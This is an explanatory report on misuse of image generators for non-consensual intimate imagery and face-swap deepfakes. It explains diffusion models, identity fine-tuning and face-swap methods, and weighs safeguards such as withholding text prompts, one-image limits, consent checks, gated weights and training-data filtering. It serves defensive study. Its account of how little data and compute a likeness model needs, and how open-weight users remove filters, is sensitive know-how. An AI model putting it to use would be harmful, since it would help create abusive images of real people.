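# Misuse of image generators for unsafe content and face-swap deepfakes, and which safeguards reduce it

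## How image generators work and how they can be misused

An image generator is a model that produces or edits pictures, usually guided by text, other pictures, or both. People use image generators for illustration, advertising, product photography and restoring old photographs. They can also produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, or put a real person's face or body into a scene without that person's consent. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic picture, video or audio recording of a real person. The word combines "deep learning" (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and "fake". Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude images of a person made or shared without that person's consent, whether they come from a camera or a model.

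The ways someone can use an image generator against a particular person depend on the inputs it accepts, the pictures its developer trained it on, and who controls the computer it runs on. Safeguards act on these same three factors, so this report explains how generators work first.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow models. The MIT course notes *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) treat both as methods for converting random noise into data in small steps. A computer stores a picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The generator starts with a list of the same length filled with random values, which would look like static on an old television, and adjusts it repeatedly until it forms a picture.

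A neural network supplies each adjustment. To train it, developers take a real picture z and some noise ε, blend the two in a random proportion, and have the network predict the direction that leads from the noise to the picture. In the simplest version the blend at time t is

x = t · z + (1 − t) · ε

so that t = 0 is pure noise, t = 1 is the clean picture, and the correct answer is z − ε. Many different pictures could lie under the same noise, so the network cannot get the answer exactly right. It settles on an average direction, towards the sort of picture that the training set contains. To generate something new, the system starts from fresh noise and follows the network's direction u in n small steps of size h = 1/n:

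new x = x + h · u(x, t)

Stable Diffusion 3, a widely known model, takes 50 such steps. A diffusion model in the narrow sense may also add a little new noise along the way, but the difference hardly matters for misuse. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of diffusion models as progressively adding noise to data, then learning to reverse the process.

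A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about three million numbers, which makes it hard to process directly, so nearly all systems first compress it with an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one that shrinks the picture and one that restores it. A typical compressed version has about 12,000 numbers. The system turns noise into a picture entirely in this compressed form, and the restoring network then converts the result back into pixels.

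### Conditioning and guidance

Without further input, this procedure produces a random image resembling those in the training set. Conditioning is any input that steers the result. With text conditioning, a separate language model turns the user's description into lists of numbers that capture its meaning. The image network then uses those numbers at every step through attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of the text for each patch of the picture. Because the network was trained on captioned pictures, it can give a direction towards pictures that fit the description.

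Plain conditioning turned out to be too weak. Pictures often fitted their descriptions poorly, which Holderrieth and Erives put down to imperfect training and to the many wrong captions on the web. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the developer blanks out the caption some of the time, so that a single network learns to give a direction both with a description and without one. At generation time the system computes both and combines them:

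ũ(x | y) = (1 − w) · u(x | ∅) + w · u(x | y)

Here x is the half-finished picture, y is the condition, and ∅ stands for a blank condition. The term u(x | ∅) is the direction the network gives with no instruction, u(x | y) is the direction it gives with the instruction, and w is the guidance weight. The result, ũ, is the direction that the system follows. The formula is easier to read once rearranged as

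ũ(x | y) = u(x | ∅) + w · [u(x | y) − u(x | ∅)]

which takes the unsteered direction and adds w times the difference that the instruction makes. At w = 0 the instruction has no effect. At w = 1 the result is plain conditioning, and above 1 the system overshoots on purpose. Suppose the unsteered direction would brighten some pixel by 2 units and the instructed direction by 3. With w = 4 the system brightens it by 2 + 4 × (3 − 2) = 6. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight that is smaller by one, so their 0 is the 1 used here.)

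With a guidance weight above 1, the output no longer follows the distribution that the network learned, and the only justification for using such a weight is that it works. Holderrieth and Erives think almost any AI-generated picture a person sees was made with a weight of 4 or more. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but makes them more alike. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) still lists guidance as a standard component of modern systems. In the formula, y can be a sentence, a photograph, or both.

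### How a photograph becomes an input

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the developer Black Forest Labs, describes one simple way to give an image generator a picture as input. The system compresses the user's photograph, cuts it into small units called tokens, and appends these to the tokens of the picture being generated. Attention then links every patch of the new picture to every patch of the photograph, and position labels distinguish the two sets of tokens. Without a photograph, the same design works as an ordinary text-to-image model.

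Batifol and colleagues note that this design extends readily to several input pictures, each with its own label, though they focused on single pictures at the time. Other developers have since trained models directly on multi-image input. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes a training set of several hundred thousand examples, each with two to four input pictures, where every picture has a role such as identity, garment, object, scene or style. Harmless uses include trying on clothes and placing a product in a room. *Keep The Essentials* (2026) notes that recent large models accept reference pictures natively, so one model can now both generate images from scratch and edit them.

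A model can reproduce a person from a photograph in a new image because its training included examples in which the output had to show the same subject as the input. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) groups the methods by where the identity is kept. It can be kept in the request, with the model inferring it from the supplied photograph each time; in the model's parameters, after further training on that person; or in a stored profile outside the model. An older kind of add-on, which *SwiftPie* (2026) reviews, uses a separate network to extract identity features from a photograph and feed them into the generator, with no training on the individual.

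Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells the stored-profile method, so their finding that it performs best deserves some caution. They make a less self-serving observation that likeness drifts when a user edits the same picture repeatedly, when the person is small in the frame, or when several people share it. They also point out that a face-recognition score may not match the judgement of people who know the subject. This matters for abuse because the audience often knows the subject, and a flawed likeness can still be recognisable.

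Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of pictures. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) paired just three to five photographs of one subject with a rare word and trained the model until the word stood for that subject. An extra term in the training objective preserved the model's ability to depict other members of the same class. A user could then put the word in any description and get the subject in poses, places and lighting that none of the photographs contained. The 30 test subjects were objects and animals, but the method works on people too. A variant called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of downloadable model variants, training a LoRA to depict a particular person can take as few as 20 pictures and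 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

Fine-tuning gives the model several views of a person instead of a single reference photograph. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (2025) notes that fine-tuning often preserves identity better but takes more time and computing. It also produces a file, and anyone who obtains that file can generate images of the person without having a photograph of them. This probably matters more for abuse than the better likeness.

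### Four kinds of output

Studies of misuse count different things, and the differences are partly technical. The table uses a harmless portrait of a woman in a blue coat outside a library as an example. For each kind of output, it shows what the output would take from the portrait and gives an innocent picture made by the same operation.

| Output | What the portrait supplies | Where the rest comes from | Innocent equivalent |
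|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content showing no real person | Nothing | The instruction and the training data | An invented stranger reading on a bench |
| Undressing | Everything except the clothed area | The model repaints that area | The blue coat becomes a yellow raincoat |
| Face swap | The face | A second picture supplies body, pose and setting | Her face on a photograph of a mountaineer |
| Scene synthesis | Her likeness | The model draws a wholly new picture | She rows a boat on a lake |

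A photo of a clothed woman contains no information about the body under her clothes, so a model that "undresses" her generates a body based on what it learned from other bodies. The picture harms her because viewers connect it with her, and her real face, posture and surroundings make that connection hard to dismiss.

The table's rows are less distinct than they appear. A model that accepts several images can produce a face swap by redrawing the whole picture, without pasting anything. Scene synthesis may not need a photograph at the time of the request if the user has a model fine-tuned on the person, or if the person is famous enough to appear often in the training data. A real person in an invented scene also does not fit neatly into any of the four categories in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (Mirsky and Lee, 2020). The paper classes face swaps as "replacement" and the removal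 of clothes as "editing". It uses "synthesis" for creating people who do not exist, and "reenactment" for using one person's movements to drive another's face or body.

The term "nudification" is also used inconsistently. It often means undressing, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an online community, applies it to any use of generative AI to make sexually explicit imagery of real people without their consent, which includes sexual face swaps. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for "nudification" simply because they define it differently.

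### Consent, and the separate case of children

Whether a nude picture is NCII depends on consent. An adult may pose for nude photographs, publish them, or ask a generator for a nude picture of herself, but the same picture is abuse if someone else makes or circulates it without her agreement. Consent to one use does not extend to others. For example, a woman who posts a holiday photograph in a swimsuit has not agreed to let a stranger alter it with software.

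A safety classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt or picture breaks a content policy, can detect nudity with some reliability, but it cannot tell from the picture whether the person shown consented. A provider can forbid all nudity, which also blocks art, medical images and images of consenting adults, or it can look for evidence of consent outside the picture, for instance by verifying that the user is the person shown. Sexual content about invented adults does not raise the question of consent, though a provider may still want to block it for other reasons.

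Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) differs from NCII in that consent is never at issue, because a child cannot give it. Many countries make it a crime to produce, share or even possess CSAM, and a growing number extend the prohibition to synthetic images. These laws also restrict research. A laboratory can test a filter by generating a thousand pictures of adult nudity, but doing the same with CSAM could be a serious offence, whatever the purpose. Evidence therefore comes largely from hotlines, police and the few organisations with legal permission to examine the material, while laboratory tests rely on substitutes such as adult nudity or a model's ability to draw children in ordinary settings. It is often unclear how well results from these substitutes apply to CSAM.

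### From skilled face swapping to one photograph

Face swaps came first. Mirsky and Lee recount that at the end of 2017, a Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Software based on the method was circulating by 2018.

These early programs used an autoencoder in which one shared network reduced any face to a compact description of its expression and pose, and two other networks, one for each person, rebuilt faces from such descriptions. To make a swap, the program took the description of one person's face and rebuilt it with the other person's network, which produced the second person's face with the first person's expression. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a mature version. This program extracted large sets of faces from a video of each person and had to be trained for each pair. Larger sets generally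 gave better results. The researchers allowed about three hours of training even for a quick comparison at 96 by 96 pixels.

Petrov and colleagues likened their program to a point-and-shoot camera, but *From Celebrities to Anyone* describes it as a tool that required substantial expertise and remained limited to skilled users. Both descriptions may be fair, since software that suits a video hobbyist can still be too difficult for nearly everyone else. The need for a lot of footage also gave people who were not famous some accidental protection.

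Face-swapping methods have moved from autoencoders to diffusion models, which now produce the most realistic results and best keep the face recognisable, according to the technical survey *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026). The larger change is that people can now use such tools without technical knowledge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes applications to which a user uploads one picture of another person, such as a yearbook photograph or a social media post, and receives an undressed version within minutes. The operator supplies the model, the computer and usually the prompt. General-purpose generators have been used for the same purpose. Around the start of 2026, users of the platform X had its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs.

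### Hosted services, open weights and the points where a safeguard can act

A hosted service runs on the provider's computers. Every request and finished picture passes through them, so the provider can block either, keep records, suspend accounts or change the rules quickly. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Its developer may include a filter, but the user controls the computer and can leave the filter out. The developer also can't recall copies that people already have.

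How a model is released also affects how users can give it a person's likeness. Users of a closed model cannot fine-tune its parameters themselves, so, as Ren and colleagues explain, they depend mainly on reference photographs, which the provider can inspect. Users of an open-weight model can fine-tune it or supply reference photographs in private. The distinction is not absolute, because a company can build stored identity profiles on top of someone else's closed model, as Phota Labs does, and an abusive hosted service can run an open-weight model under an operator who does not want to check anything.

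A safeguard can act at six points between the making of a model and the spread of a picture:

- Training data: developers can remove sexual pictures, or pictures of children, before training begins. The effect stays with every copy of the model, although later fine-tuning can put back what the developer took out.
- Model weights: developers can also train a model not to produce certain content. Batifol and colleagues report using classifier-based filtering and adversarial training against NCII and CSAM. This too travels with the weights and is open to reversal by further training.
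- Accepted inputs: a provider decides whether users may type free text, upload a photograph, or combine several pictures. The decision binds only those who use the provider's own interface.
- Request check: before any drawing starts, a classifier screens the prompt and the uploaded pictures.
- Output check: a classifier screens the finished picture before the user receives it. This costs the provider a wasted generation each time, but it can catch a bad result from a request that looked harmless.
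- Distribution: other companies can refuse to carry the picture, the model or the service. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* counts search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, developer platforms and payment processors among them, alongside the channels where the images circulate. For a picture that someone has already made on a private computer, this is the only one of the six points left.

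## Reasoning from design: withholding text prompts and limiting image inputs

Restricting which inputs a service accepts is probably the easiest of the six safeguards to adopt, because the provider doesn't have to retrain the model or build a classifier. The provider can remove the text box, so that users supply only pictures, or refuse multi-image input, so that users supply one picture at a time. The case for either restriction comes from reasoning about the service's design, specifically about where the parts of a harmful picture have to come from.

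### The channel argument

A harmful picture of a real person needs both an identity, meaning enough likeness for viewers to recognise someone, and harmful content, such as nudity, injury or a compromising scene. A nude picture of an invented adult doesn't expose any real person, and an ordinary portrait of a real woman has no harmful content.

Both ingredients must reach the picture through the text, the input images or the model's weights. Here, "weights" also covers anything the operator fixes in advance, including a prompt that the operator wrote and the user never sees.

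Closing a channel therefore helps only when no other open channel supplies the same ingredient. Let I be the set of open channels that can supply the identity, and H the set that can supply the harmful content. Someone can make the picture as long as neither set is empty. Closing channel c prevents it only if

I \ {c} = ∅ or H \ {c} = ∅

where the backslash means "without" and ∅ is the empty set.

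Suppose a tool accepts text and one photograph, and the target is a private person whose face the model never learned. Only the photograph can supply the identity, so I = {image}. If the photograph is ordinary, only the text can introduce the harmful content, so H = {text}. Refusing either input stops the abuse. If the target is instead a film star who appears thousands of times in the training data, I becomes {image, weights}. Refusing photographs then no longer protects her, but refusing text still does.

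The claim that text cannot supply a private person's identity is the step most open to doubt, though it seems right for most people. *VETO* (2026), a study of how to protect photographs from AI editing, notes that a generic description does not reliably specify the appearance of someone who is not a public figure. Epstein, Jabri and colleagues (2023) start from a similar observation in *Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation*, that ordinary users often want details that are hard or impossible to put into words. A long description of someone with very distinctive features might specify their appearance better. The test instructions in *VETO* describe a scenario and leave the person's looks to the photograph. The study also illustrates the other half of the argument, because protecting the photograph did not stop the editor from drawing a wine glass that the prompt asked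 for.

A likeness can also move from one channel to another. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect pictures before publication, distinguishes editing a particular image from extracting an identity that a system can reuse, and places face manipulation on the boundary between the two. Once a tool holds a reusable identity in a fine-tuned model or a saved profile, that identity belongs with the weights rather than with image inputs, and limiting uploads does not restrict its use.

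The table applies the argument to five interfaces, assuming a private person, a model that can draw the content in question, and no filters. "Built in" means the operator fixed the function in advance.

| Interface | Unsafe content showing no real person | Undressing | Face swap | Scene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Yes | No, there is no photograph to alter | No | Only if the weights already hold the person |
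| One image, no text | Only if the image contains it or it is built in | Only if built in | Only if the operator supplies the other picture | Only if the scene is built in |
| Two images, no text | Only if an image contains it or it is built in | Only if built in | Yes, if the tool merges faces | In part, since the second picture can supply a setting |
| Text and one image | Yes | Yes | Not directly, though text can describe a similar result | Yes |
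| Text and several images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Published systems demonstrate several of these entries, including face swapping without text and scene synthesis from one photograph, but the entries on undressing without text are based only on reasoning. Some of the "yes" entries also depend on the assumption about capability, and become "perhaps" if a developer has kept nudity out of the training data, because a text request for it may then fail.

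### What withholding text removes

A text box lets users request anything the model can draw, in wording the developer never thought to test. Without one, the output can contain only what the uploaded pictures show and what the tool's fixed function adds.

*Stable-Layers* (2026) presents a model that splits a supplied picture into separate layers, and argues that this leaves less room for misuse than open-ended synthesis. The argument is a brief answer in a publication checklist, without measurements to support it. It is still plausible, because a tool that only separates a picture into layers adds little new content.

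Face swapping survives the loss of text because it never needed any. The early autoencoder programs took none. Vu, Do and colleagues (2022), in *Face Swapping as A Simple Arithmetic Operation*, reduced the task to an addition. They used StyleGAN, an older kind of face generator that draws a face from a long list of numbers called a code. A small network learned to extract the part of the code that records "style", meaning pose, expression, lighting and background. What remains after subtracting the style is the identity. To swap a face, the program computes

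new code = identity(source) + style(target)

and the generator draws the result. The source is the person whose face the user wants, and the target is the picture that receives it. Two photographs determine everything in the output.

A recent model does the same with a modern generator. Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping*, started from a text-to-image flow model and turned it into a face swapper called ALADDIN. Its formula is

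swap = target − σ · v(target, σ, source)

Here σ is a fixed noise level and v is the direction the network predicts when conditioned on the source face. The minus sign is there because v points towards the noise. In effect, the system treats the target photograph as a slightly noisy picture and cleans it up in a single step, towards a version with the source face. The base model still needs a text input, so the researchers used the same fixed phrase describing a portrait for every swap, and the user doesn't type anything.

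Software can easily recognise whose face was used in the swaps. Shchekotov and colleagues ran 1,000 swaps and had a face-recognition model that they had not used in training compare each result with all 1,000 source faces. For one version of ALADDIN, it ranked the right person first 96.3 per cent of the time. Results on casual snapshots may be worse, because the test used good-quality portraits and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose which saved versions of the model to report. They also found that likeness suffers when the two people differ greatly in age.

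The researchers penalised changes outside the face during training, so the model learned to preserve the target's hair, clothing and background. If the target is a sexual picture, the harmful content is already in it, and the model only has to preserve it. A face-swapping model probably does not need to have learned anything about nudity, so removing sexual pictures from its training data would do little. Screening the uploaded pictures or the finished result would address the problem more directly.

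Removing the user's text box also does not stop harmful functions that the operator has built in. In many of the undressing applications described earlier, the user uploads one photograph and the operator has already supplied the prompt. This safeguard therefore protects people only when the operator is honest and the fixed function is harmless. *Stable-Layers* offers protection because its functions are so limited, and the missing text box is just one sign of that.

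### What it costs to withhold text

The main loss from withholding text prompts is instruction-based editing. People can now turn a blue coat yellow, remove a stranger from a holiday photograph or repair a scratched print by describing the change in a sentence. Without text, they would need a dedicated tool for each job or the skill to do it by hand. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (2026), a study of image-editing methods, lists creative work, accessibility and education among the benefits of general editing. People who cannot easily use a mouse or a brush would lose more than most.

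A provider could recover some of this by offering a menu of fixed edits, such as replacing a background or sharpening a face. It could test every edit before offering it, which is impossible with free text. The menu would never cover everything people want, and each new edit would need its own check. Even "change clothing" could be used to undress people if the model replaced their clothes with revealing ones.

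Withholding text prompts also leaves the provider with less to screen, and a prompt often reveals what the user intends. A provider that used to check the prompt and the input image together, for example, can check only the image. This hardly matters for a narrow tool, but with a tool that merges any two pictures, the provider would have to infer from the pictures alone what the user is trying to make.

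### What a one-image limit blocks

Limiting the number of images is meant to prevent a narrower kind of misuse, the direct merging of two people's pictures. If an editor accepts text and several images, a user can supply one person's face and another's body, or photographs of two private people and an instruction to place them together. An editor limited to one image can take only one person's likeness from it. It has no second photograph to put the face on, and if the other person is not famous, the model cannot recreate their likeness from its training.

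The limit counts files, but one file can show several people, as in a photograph of two colleagues at a party. A provider that wants to prevent such combinations has to check what each picture shows as well as how many there are.

Text-driven edits of a single photograph remain, including undressing and scene synthesis. In 2023, Epstein and colleagues showed an early form of scene synthesis that copied the appearance of an object or animal from one real photograph into a scene described in text, without fine-tuning. They warned that the method could be used to insert a public figure into a picture of illicit activity, and chose not to generate people in their experiments.

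Later work does generate people. In *FaithfulFaces*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns one photograph of a face and a written description into a video of that person in the described scene. They tested it on 600 videos, pairing 30 people with 20 scenes that make a likeness hard to keep, such as boxing and ballet. On a face-similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, their system averaged 0.54, against 0.46 for the best of ten other systems. A photograph that did not show the face from the front still worked, although similarity fell by about a quarter. Limiting users to one image would not affect this system, because it needs only one.

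The one-image limit therefore gives a private person only partial protection against fakes. Someone who cannot paste a face onto an existing sexual picture may still be able to upload the face and describe a similar picture in words. The two results differ technically, but the person in them may not care which method produced the image. Other safeguards would then have to look for harmful content only in the text, which a prompt filter can check, and in the one permitted photograph.

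### What people use several images for

Black Forest Labs, the developer of the FLUX models, calls the feature multi-reference editing. According to its documentation, FLUX 3 accepts one to ten images per request. The user refers to each image by number and states in the prompt what it should contribute, such as the room from image 1 and the lamp from image 2. Boxes drawn on the images can mark which object to take and where to put it, though the company describes placement as a strong hint, not a guarantee.

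The page mostly describes ordinary commercial uses: placing a product in a scene, putting a logo on an object, restyling a photograph after an artwork, and dressing a person in garments from other photographs. Black Forest Labs' *What is multi-reference editing?* adds interior design with furniture from several photographs, and fashion spreads that keep the same character across pictures. One FLUX 3 example puts three paintings onto three coins in a hand, which requires four input images, one for the scene and one for each painting.

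A one-image limit would end all of these uses in their present form. A text description can replace a reference image when any lamp will do, but a furniture shop wants to show the lamp it sells. A two-image limit would preserve the simplest uses, such as placing one product in one room, but it would also allow face swaps again. Because a face swap needs only two images and many legitimate tasks need at least two, no limit on the number of images can block face swaps without also blocking those tasks.

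Services already limit the number of input images, apparently for technical reasons. The FLUX.2 limits ranged from a recommended six images to ten, depending on the version, and one version also capped total pixels. Wei, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *UniRef-Image-Edit*, treated another editor's typical limit of two or three images as a shortcoming to overcome. Developers are competing to accept more images, so a provider that accepted only one for safety would give up a feature its rivals advertise.

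### Limits that apply only to pictures of people

Many of these uses involve no person, so a provider could adopt a narrower rule that allows any number of pictures of objects and rooms but only one that shows a person. The rule would not affect product scenes or interiors. Virtual try-on would still work if the garment photographs showed only garments, but clothing shops often photograph clothes on models.

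The rule would also block several photographs of the same person, which help a system keep a character consistent. A better version would allow any number of pictures but only one identity across them. The provider would have to compare faces to enforce this, which means processing biometric data about people who may never have used the service. The comparison would make mistakes with siblings, poor lighting and old photographs.

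Either version still rules out innocent pictures of several people, such as a family portrait of relatives who live in different countries. Developers clearly want to support such pictures. Half of the 40,000 training examples that Wei and colleagues built for combining pictures show several people interacting.

A people-only limit also does not reduce the single-photograph problem. To address undressing, the provider has to restrict what users may do to one picture of a real person, as X tried to do with Grok in early 2026.

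### Consent checks

Asking for consent more directly addresses what makes these pictures abusive. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026) recommends that services verify consent before edits that depend on someone's identity, warn users who edit faces, and limit how fast anyone can send requests. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* proposes requiring explicit consent for portrait edits that preserve identity and letting people opt out by asking the system to suppress their likeness. Both papers are about editing methods, and neither describes a working check.

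A service cannot easily tell whether the person in a photograph has consented to an edit. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* calls for "explicit user consent for identifiable individuals", but the consent that matters is that of the person in the photograph, who may not be the user. A box that the user ticks therefore proves very little. A live camera check can show that the user is the person in the photograph, which would permit self-portraits and exclude most abuse. It would also exclude a parent restoring a picture of a dead grandparent, and a photographer whose client agreed by email. An opt-out puts the work on potential victims, who have to know about the service and may have to give it a photograph so that it can recognise them.

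*BlurGuard* (2025), a paper on protecting photographs from AI editing, suggests authorisation systems that keep unverified users away from editing models. Verifying a user's identity does not show that the person pictured consented, but it might deter some people because a complaint could lead to their being identified.

### Gated weights and staged release

Researchers who publish models face a similar choice between restricting who gets the weights and releasing the parts of a system separately. ALADDIN, a one-step face swapper, is a useful example because its developers explain their reasoning. They acknowledge that a one-step model makes non-consensual and deceptive pictures easier to produce at scale. One swap takes 0.29 seconds on a high-end chip, compared with 5.8 seconds for the best comparable multi-step model.

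ALADDIN's developers chose a staged release. They first published a classifier that recognises pictures made by ALADDIN, and the code is also public. The weights will be available only to researchers who apply, under terms that forbid impersonation, fraud and non-consensual content. The developers defend releasing anything by arguing that convincing face-swap tools are already public, so people who build detectors need training examples at least as good as what attackers' tools produce. The argument is reasonable but not disinterested, since one of the researchers works for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that also supported the project.

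Each part of the release protects less than it may seem to. Shchekotov and colleagues note that the classifier is specific to their model and is not a general deepfake detector. Restricting access to the weights also has limited effect, because the code is public and training takes little compute. The main model took about 4.5 hours on four high-end chips and a refined version another 50 minutes, roughly 21 chip-hours in total. The earlier model they compare it with took almost 13 days on four slower chips. A capable team could probably reproduce ALADDIN without applying for access. Gating still keeps the trained weights from people who can't train the model themselves, and it leaves a record of who asked for them.

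Other projects have made lighter commitments:

- *Loki* (2026), a method for animating portraits, promises to release code and weights under terms that prohibit non-consensual or deceptive content.
- *NEP* (2025), an image editor, combines filtered training images with a licence for research only.
- Yue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *InsightTok*, improved how faithfully a generator reproduces faces. They restrict their models to non-commercial academic research, and left personal names and identity labels out of part of the training.
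- Wang and colleagues plan to publish the code for *FaithfulFaces* but not the training videos or the face images taken from them.

These measures differ in what happens when someone ignores them. Filtering the training data protects every copy of the model until someone trains it further. Gating the weights, as with ALADDIN, keeps the model from people without access unless the file leaks or someone rebuilds the model. A licence can't prevent misuse, because the file works equally well for a person who breaks its terms, but it gives the developer grounds for a complaint if the developer learns who was responsible. Several of these statements were plans when published, and a plan to attach terms of use is weak evidence that anyone will enforce them.

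### People who hold the weights

The most serious objection to any interface limit, raised earlier, is that it restricts only people who use the provider's interface. Anyone with the model's weights can also modify the model to accept inputs it does not support.

*Mind the RefGAP* (2026) improves reference-guided editing, including head and face swapping, by adjusting how publicly released editors use attention while they run, without training or a new model. Wei and colleagues retrained a single-image editor to accept multiple images. Their main training stage used 1.8 million examples and 128 data-centre chips, which is beyond a hobbyist, but they plan to release the finished model, so others would not have to repeat the work. A one-image limit in an open-weight model therefore lasts only until one well-equipped group removes it, for reasons that may have nothing to do with abuse.

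The objection is correct, and it is decisive both for skilled people working on their own computers and for customers of abusive services, whose operators have no reason to limit anything. It has less force for people who use whatever generator is already in front of them. They may have no particular plan and no wish to install software, so a small obstacle may be enough to stop them. How much an interface limit achieves depends on how much abuse comes from this group and how many of them would look for another tool, and neither number can be worked out from the channel argument.

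### No trial has turned up

A search of research papers found no trial that withheld text prompts or a second image input and then measured misuse. A provider may have run such a test and kept the results private, or described them in news reports or company announcements, which the search did not cover. For now, the claim that either restriction reduces abuse rests on the reasoning above and on demonstrations of what particular systems can do.

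A large provider could test these limits fairly easily. It could turn off text editing or multi-image input for a random share of accounts whenever an upload contains a face, then compare their rates of abusive pictures and complaints with those of other accounts. This would not expose anyone to more risk than they already face. It would be harder to follow the users who lost the feature, and abuse might fall on one service only because they had moved to another.

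## Controlled experiments on training data and model changes

Researchers have run controlled experiments on two other safeguards, cleaning the training data and changing the model's weights. A laboratory can train two versions of a model that differ in one respect, give both the same prompts and compare their unsafe rates. The unsafe rate is the share of generated pictures that a judge labels unsafe, and it means little unless the judge and the set of prompts are known. Nearly all of these experiments use text prompts alone, so they are better evidence about sexual and violent pictures in general than about fakes of a particular person.

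### One model, seven training sets

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one text-to-image model seven times, changing only the training pictures. The full set had 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. The safety classifier LlavaGuard checked them for nine kinds of content, including violence, nudity, hate and weapons, and labelled 96,000 (1.2 per cent) unsafe. The researchers removed these pictures for one version, repeated them to raise their share in others, and also built smaller sets.

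Each finished model drew 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which seek unsafe content. LlavaGuard then judged the results.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures, with repeats | Unsafe rate, all prompts | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
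| About 8 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| About 9 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. Raising the unsafe share of the training set from zero to 1.2 per cent increased unsafe output by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5 to 9.6 per cent added less than one. A developer whose training set is badly contaminated would therefore gain little by halving the unsafe share, because most of the benefit comes from removing the last few per cent.

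On harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1 per cent of every model's pictures as unsafe, which is roughly its error rate. Ordinary users would not notice whether the developer had cleaned the training data. Cleaning matters for misuse, when someone is looking for unsafe content.

The share of unsafe pictures in the training data had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content. Removing the unsafe pictures from the original set cut the share of all outputs judged to contain nudity from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the training share, perhaps because whether a scene is hateful depends more on context than on any particular object. Weapons made up over a third of the unsafe training pictures but accounted for little of the increase in unsafe output.

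### Why proportion matters more than count

Two of the training sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, which make up 9.6 per cent of the set of 1 million and 1.2 per cent of the set of 8 million. The unsafe rate is 26.2 per cent with the smaller set and 20.6 per cent with the larger one. Adding 7 million safe pictures therefore lowered the rate by 5.6 points without removing any unsafe ones.

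Cutting the training set from 8 million pictures to 1 million made no statistically significant difference when the share of unsafe pictures stayed at 1.2 per cent, even though their number fell from 96,000 to about 12,000. The model trained on 100,000 pictures did worse, possibly because so little variety made it worse in general.

The way training works helps to explain this. Each model trained for 100,000 steps and saw 256 pictures at each step, so it saw 25.6 million pictures in total, counting repeats. If p is the unsafe share, then

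unsafe pictures seen ≈ 25.6 million × p

which does not depend on the size of the set. At 1.2 per cent the model saw about 310,000 unsafe pictures, and at 9.6 per cent about 2.5 million. The same 96,000 pictures therefore came up about three times each in the large set and about 26 times each in the small one. The network also learns an average direction from noise to picture, as explained earlier, and the unsafe share determines how much weight unsafe pictures have in that average.

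Friedrich and colleagues tested whether the share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered, or the total number shown during training. They trained another model on a set with 0.6 per cent unsafe pictures, then doubled the training time. This doubled the number of unsafe pictures shown, but the unsafe rate rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 per cent. Doubling the share without extra training raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points. This suggests that the share matters more, although the result rests on a single training run.

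### Why a cleaned model still makes unsafe pictures

The model still had an unsafe rate of 16.6 per cent when its training data contained no pictures labelled unsafe. One possible reason is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe pictures. The researchers rebuilt the clean set using four classifiers and kept a picture only if all four called it safe. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the pictures, but the unsafe rate fell only to 13.6 per cent.

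Training on 1.5 million real web photographs, filtered by LlavaGuard, tested whether pictures made by other generators had some peculiar effect. The rate rose to 23.1 per cent. The set's smaller size probably doesn't explain the increase, because training on only 769,000 synthetic pictures gave a rate of 15.3 per cent.

Friedrich and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the model combines harmless concepts. Image generators are useful largely because they can do this. A model trained on pictures of pianos and pictures of beaches can generate a piano on a beach, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of people lying down and pictures of spilled red paint could generate an image a judge would call violent. The experiments rule out some other explanations but do not demonstrate this one directly.

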